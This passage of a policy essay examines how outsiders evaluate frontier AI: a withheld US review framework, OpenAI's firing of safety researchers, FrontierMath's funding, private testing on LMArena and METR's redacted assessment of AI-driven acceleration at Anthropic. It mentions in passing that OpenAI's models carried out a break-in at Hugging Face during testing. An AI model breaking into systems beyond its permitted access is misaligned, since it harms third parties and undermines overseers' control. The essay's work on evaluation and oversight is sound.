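The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies involved. The group also asked which "trusted partners" the framework names, and what terms companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse.

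On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited legal exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged communications within government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

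There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Published test questions would soon end up in training data, and a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers. Neither reason explains why the public can't know which models the rules cover, how long a review lasts or what follows a bad result. Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find. Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified benchmarking process. Independent researchers can't audit classified questions the way they audited the physics benchmarks.

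Conner also raises the open question of whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to American models and therefore the chance to catch problems US officials miss.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need a company's staff to explain its models, records and security, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile that cooperation can be. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

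The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

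OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Both could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

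### Secret questions and the people who see them

Keeping test questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but also means that only a few people can check whether the questions are sound. A developer that sees a secret test before its rivals can choose training data, tools and model versions to suit the test.

Tests are also difficult to keep fully secret. When an evaluator tests a closed model over the internet, the questions reach the developer's servers. The test then stays secret only if the developer doesn't keep or use the questions.

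FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them.

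Epoch AI said in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 itself on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

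In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer objected that even this test would use problems that someone at OpenAI had seen. The objection is sound, because a company that has the problems can pay someone to solve them. If each problem took 20 hours at $100 an hour, solutions to all 50 would cost $100,000. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI did this or trained on the other problems. Still, readers had to trust OpenAI on this, when a better design would have settled it.

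A set of 50 problems would also miss moderate cheating. Suppose a model would score 25% without special preparation. The difference between its scores on 50 held-out problems and 250 others would have a standard error of about 7 points from chance alone. Extra training on the 250 would have to raise its score on them by roughly 13 points to give clear evidence of cheating.

Epoch AI apologised for its poor communication and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It now discloses the arrangement on the benchmark's page. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark after the June 2026 revision. Only the newer Open Problems belong entirely to Epoch AI. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check solutions to those problems, but by July 2026 only OpenAI had done so. A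 buyer can check its models' attempts as often as it likes, which could help it get results first, but there are no answers for it to look up.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena, gets its questions from the public. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

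*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many private versions of their models. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10. A developer could see all its private scores, release the best version and never publish the others. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

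Picking the best of many scores gives a developer an advantage even if the versions tested are identical. If a developer enters 27 copies of one model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 28 points above the average version's true level. About half of that lead would remain after new votes.

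Singh and colleagues tested multiple submissions on LMArena's real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But a developer that may choose its best score still benefits from that noise.

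The size of the advantage is harder to establish. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It argues that any lasting gain comes from a better model. This is a good answer to the charge of inflated scores, but "better" here means more popular with the leaderboard's voters. Developers that enter many versions can tune for those voters more effectively than developers that enter one.

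In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

The two sides also disputed who gets the leaderboard's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%, counting both groups together. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total for open models.

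Training on more Arena data seems to help a model score higher. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena notes that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be much smaller.

LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. In May 2025, it began marking a released model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the model received 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to publish a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models to users, compared with 47 it had officially retired.

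By April 2026, the rule on preliminary scores applied to every model that had been through private testing, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The rule deals fairly well with lucky scores, but Arena still lets developers test several private versions, shares conversation data with them and removes the versions from the site afterwards. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither, so developers who can enter many versions still have an advantage.

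### The case for limits on access

With wider access to models, more people could find errors, and the public would depend less on developers' own tests. Apollo Research (2026) adds that agents choose their own strategies, which makes their behaviour harder to predict and so harder to test. Developers still have reasons to restrict access, some of them strong.

Security is probably the best reason to limit who may test a model without safeguards. Such a model could be a powerful hacking tool, and each additional tester makes a leak more likely. Mistakes in outside partners' test environments also contributed to Anthropic's incidents in 2026. A developer could instead make evaluators work on its own computers, but then it would see their secret questions. Facilities that neither side controls could protect both the model and the test, though someone would have to pay for them and keep them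 secure.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing access altogether. A competitor could learn from a model's visible reasoning or try to train its own model on it, but a few trusted evaluators can agree to keep the reasoning confidential. Such agreements should cover technical details but leave evaluators free to publish their conclusions, as METR's terms did.

Delay also hurts developers. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about a fifth in 30 days, so waiting a month gives rivals time to catch up. But a review need not delay a release by its full length if testing starts while the developer is still preparing the launch.

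### Proposals for new rules

One proposal is to guarantee evaluators a minimum level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but "adequate" is open to wide interpretation. Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies, want some evaluators to receive at least a model's unedited reasoning, according to againstmoloch's *AI Radar #28*.

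A useful rule would specify how many tokens evaluators can use as well as a minimum number of days. In the earlier example of a capped connection, the runs alone would take 35 days, longer than the US review period. The rule would also give evaluators both a version without safeguards and the final version with safeguards. If the developer changed the model late, evaluators would need time to repeat the most important tests.

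From January 2028, Illinois law will instead require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These audits can show whether a company followed its own safety rules, but they don't necessarily measure what its newest model can do. If the current trend in METR's measurements continues, models' time horizons will have grown about twelvefold by the time the law takes effect.

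Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training. He argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since OpenAI's models carried it out during testing. Earlier access would also give evaluators time to adapt their tools before the final version was ready. But a model keeps changing during training, so early results can't replace a final check, and evaluators would need continuous and much more sensitive access.

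A law could also stop developers from suing researchers or closing their accounts for testing public models in good faith, provided the researchers followed rules on security and disclosure. This protection would not give anyone access to unreleased models. Evaluators would need a separate right of access that does not depend on their previous findings. Employees would need clear rules about what they may tell an evaluator, and protection from dismissal when they follow those rules. Such rules might have prevented the dispute at OpenAI, or at least made it easier to judge.

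Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded testing body with a mostly independent board and government oversight. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological risks and deception (MINT Research, *Regulation and Governance*, 2026). The body would cover open and closed models from any country, and could eventually make its approval a condition of selling them. Pooled funding would make testers less dependent on any one developer's goodwill, especially if contributions were compulsory. Testers would still depend on the industry as a whole unless the board could set the budget, choose the tests and publish bad results without the companies' consent.

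## What insiders and outsiders know about the rate of progress

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast the company was improving its models and how much AI contributed to that speed. Outsiders have to estimate both from public benchmark scores and whatever the company chooses to publish. METR could also use internal records, and it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

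### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment. The work took about two and a half people working full-time, for a total of roughly half a person-year. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data, and shared training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

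METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its estimates therefore depend on scores that Anthropic measured, and any flaw in Anthropic's testing would affect those estimates.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The benchmark evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

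| Basis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects the size of a point on the scale. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted about equally well, so the second row is a better guide to what the benchmarks can show. The benchmarks make some acceleration likely but don't establish a doubling. METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence, and Brinsa reports that the team was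 not unanimous.

### Why other developers' models lower the estimate

Suppose Anthropic's best score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 19 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9. If the best score from any developer is now also rising by 19 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 means that it rose by nearly 14 points a year before then. On these assumptions, the two estimates differ only in the rate of progress before October 2025.

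METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 10 points a year is too low and the true acceleration is closer to 1.4. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, so their scores exaggerated their progress and 1.9 is closer to the truth. The second explanation requires the tuning to have increased during the earlier period, because a constant amount would have raised scores without changing how fast they grew.

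Both figures could also be right. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 9 points higher on the AECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Anthropic was behind. A company that catches up improves faster than the frontier does. The 1.9 would then describe Anthropic and the 1.4 the industry, and some of Anthropic's extra speed would come from adopting methods that others had already shown to work. The 1.4 deserves more weight as an estimate of how fast the frontier is moving.

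### What the trend looks like without internal models

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Someone who looks only at the public models, he writes, can argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but the internal models make that hard to maintain.

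A jump and a lasting change look the same for a while. Suppose the old rate is 10 points a year. In one case it doubles in October 2025. In the other it stays the same, but a single model adds 5 points in April 2026:

| Gain since October 2025 | Rate doubles | One jump of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 10 points | 10 points |
| July 2026 | 15 points | 12.5 points |
| October 2026 | 20 points | 15 points |

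Someone whose data end in April can't tell the two cases apart. By October they differ by 5 points, which is enough to notice if the scores are accurate to within a point or two. Telling them apart therefore requires scores from the newest models, which are the ones a company is most likely to still be keeping private.

METR put unreleased models on the same timeline by using the date each became available to most Anthropic staff. A constant delay between that date and public release would shift every model equally and leave the trend unchanged, but a growing delay would make progress look slower to outsiders. If the delay rose from one month to four over a year, outsiders would see 12 months of progress spread over 15, and an acceleration of 1.9 would look like 1.5.

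### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said AI had led people to try many experiments that they used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

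METR is less sure what caused the acceleration, but it ruled out faster growth in training compute, the usual explanation for faster progress. It also thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment or see the redacted material, considers the result more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Her argument goes roughly like this, with illustrative numbers:

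- Better algorithms supply 60% of progress and growth in training compute supplies 40%. To double the total without faster growth in compute, the contribution of algorithms has to rise from 0.6 to 1.6, or 2.7-fold.
- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold.
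- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold.

She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is only weak support for her result, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counts for 70%, researchers need to be only four times as fast in the second step, and if it counts for 30%, they need to be 26 times as fast. The 12-fold figure also comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The argument still explains why a researcher can feel many times more productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

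AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon could.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

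In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research at the company significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

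The public wording was true of the company's central estimate, but it would have been equally true of an estimate of 1.3. It also presented a close call without qualification. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. As Cotra explains, a model crosses the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

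In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. That conclusion is slightly premature, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past, while METR used the average rate since March 2024. If Anthropic's progress was slow for part of that period, the ratio under the policy is lower than METR's.

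Insiders' evidence can also be poor, as with the staff survey that Anthropic relied on to assess Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the model posed very little risk of automating research but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially long before automating it. By October, METR judged that AI was speeding up research substantially.

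### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the assessment's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions.

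According to Bot Mutiny, the missing information includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details about bottlenecks matter most for the future. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so readers have to take the most alarming part of the assessment on trust.

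Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument has some force, because describing which training methods are working would help competitors, and faster competitors would worsen the problem that METR was investigating. Even a single number can help a rival by showing how much improvement is possible.

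The argument for withholding the evidence is much weaker when it would be shown in confidence to people who don't build AI. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the company a week to provide it or justify each redaction. Anthropic refused on 4 December. The company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), broadly accepts METR's conclusions and concedes that the redactions make them hard for others to verify.

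Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks. He adds that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which Anthropic could reduce by letting committee members or their advisers read the document at its office, without copies.

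METR's independence also has limits. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

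Still, there are reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. It disclosed these problems and criticised the redactions anyway. According to Mowshowitz, its team had also not expected to find substantial acceleration.

### What Anthropic publishes unprompted

While METR was working at Anthropic, the company published its own figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These measures complement benchmarks because they describe how a company makes its models rather than what the models can do. Like the losses and work records that OpenAI publishes, they don't require hard test questions.

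A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the share of AI research and development that Claude leads as 26%. It is hard to infer speed from this share. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people did the rest as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. If AI also made people faster at the other 74%, they could do far more. Repeated measurements could show whether automation is spreading, as long as Anthropic doesn't change what it counts as led by Claude.

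Mowshowitz relays the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads research at the company by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. It is good that Anthropic volunteers this data, because anyone can now make such a projection and argue with it, but a company can publish figures without letting anyone verify them. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 26% itself or the measure of computing power, which covers the subject on which Anthropic cancelled METR's check.

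### Who foresaw the pace

If insiders know more about current progress, they should also be better at predicting it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders came closest and were slightly too optimistic.

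The groups with more access to information forecast more accurately, but differences in prior optimism could produce the same ranking. Suppose that leaders always forecast four doublings of some measure, experts three and superforecasters two, whatever evidence they have. If the true figure is 3.8, the leaders come closest and are slightly too optimistic, as Todd found. If it is 2.2, the superforecasters do. Todd scored many questions, but they all cover the same unusually fast period, so they are closer to one test than to many.

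Private information also covers only the near future. A company that uses its models internally four months before release knows roughly what the public will have in four months, but in an 18-month forecast it still has to guess the remaining 14.

Some of the worst forecasting errors did not come from a lack of inside information. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's earlier essay, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue at frontier companies excluding Google had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Forecasters could have extrapolated from that growth without access to an internal model. The superforecasters probably assumed that such growth could not last, which is a sensible assumption in most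 fields.

People with some access and cautious expectations also did badly. Cotra's January forecast for METR's time horizon was much too low, although METR tests models for several companies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted Anthropic's reports of productivity gains. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its staff work four times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz, who had no special access, was not surprised by METR's result, because he had taken the companies' own warnings at face value.

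Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, underestimated progress. He predicted that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The gap is partly because Epoch AI has since corrected faulty problems that held scores down.

Prior expectations therefore seem to explain more of the ranking than private information does. Company leaders also have an advantage unrelated to foresight, because they decide how much to spend on computing and when to release a model. Comparing leaders' forecasts about their own company with their forecasts about competitors could help separate these explanations. If private information helps them, they should do clearly better on their own company. Forecasts from a period of slower progress would also help, since habitual optimists would miss by a lot.

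Outsiders can't conclude that company leaders will be right next time. Private information is much better evidence about the present rate of progress, which METR went to Anthropic to measure.

### Ways to close the gap

Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations in the company long term, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both support the idea. If METR's project needed two and a half people for eleven weeks, repeating it at five companies twice a year would take only about five full-time staff.

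The terms of access matter more than the cost. METR's experience suggests three rules that a company should accept in advance. It should not cancel a check once work has begun. It should agree on a short list of results it may not redact, such as the growth rate of internal models and the evaluators' estimate of AI's contribution. It should also wait a fixed time before hiring anyone who has evaluated it. Without these rules, embedded evaluators would learn a lot but could tell the public only what the company allowed.

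Standard disclosures would make companies easier to compare. A useful minimum would be for companies to publish, within three months, the date each model came into wide internal use and its score on an agreed set of tests. This would let outsiders distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump, without revealing how the company trained the model. The figures would be somewhat out of date, since METR's time horizon grows by nearly 80% in three months at the current rate, but late figures are far better than not knowing that a model exists. Companies could still choose flattering definitions, so an evaluator would have to audit a sample.

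Neither remedy works if a company refuses to take part. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full METR assessment, because Anthropic could not decline a subpoena as easily as a letter from a British committee. Legal duties can also make companies more forthcoming. Anthropic made its most direct public statement about the threshold in the stock market filing, where misleading investors can have legal consequences. But such filings have their own bias, since companies tend to list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits.

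Governments would also need people who can interpret the evidence. A report from the US think tank IFP describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The report recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop ways to verify such arrangements. But the US government has kept its testing framework secret, so giving officials the evidence would not necessarily inform the public. A law could require officials to publish a summary of the evidence and let an independent body read the rest.

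The case for compelled disclosure is stronger if governments regulate the pace of progress. According to White, Amodei has proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Suppose the law limited progress to 1.5 times the historical rate. By METR's estimates, Anthropic would comply if the right figure is 1.4 and break the law if it is 1.9. A regulator could not tell from the public evidence which figure is right, and would need at least the access METR had.
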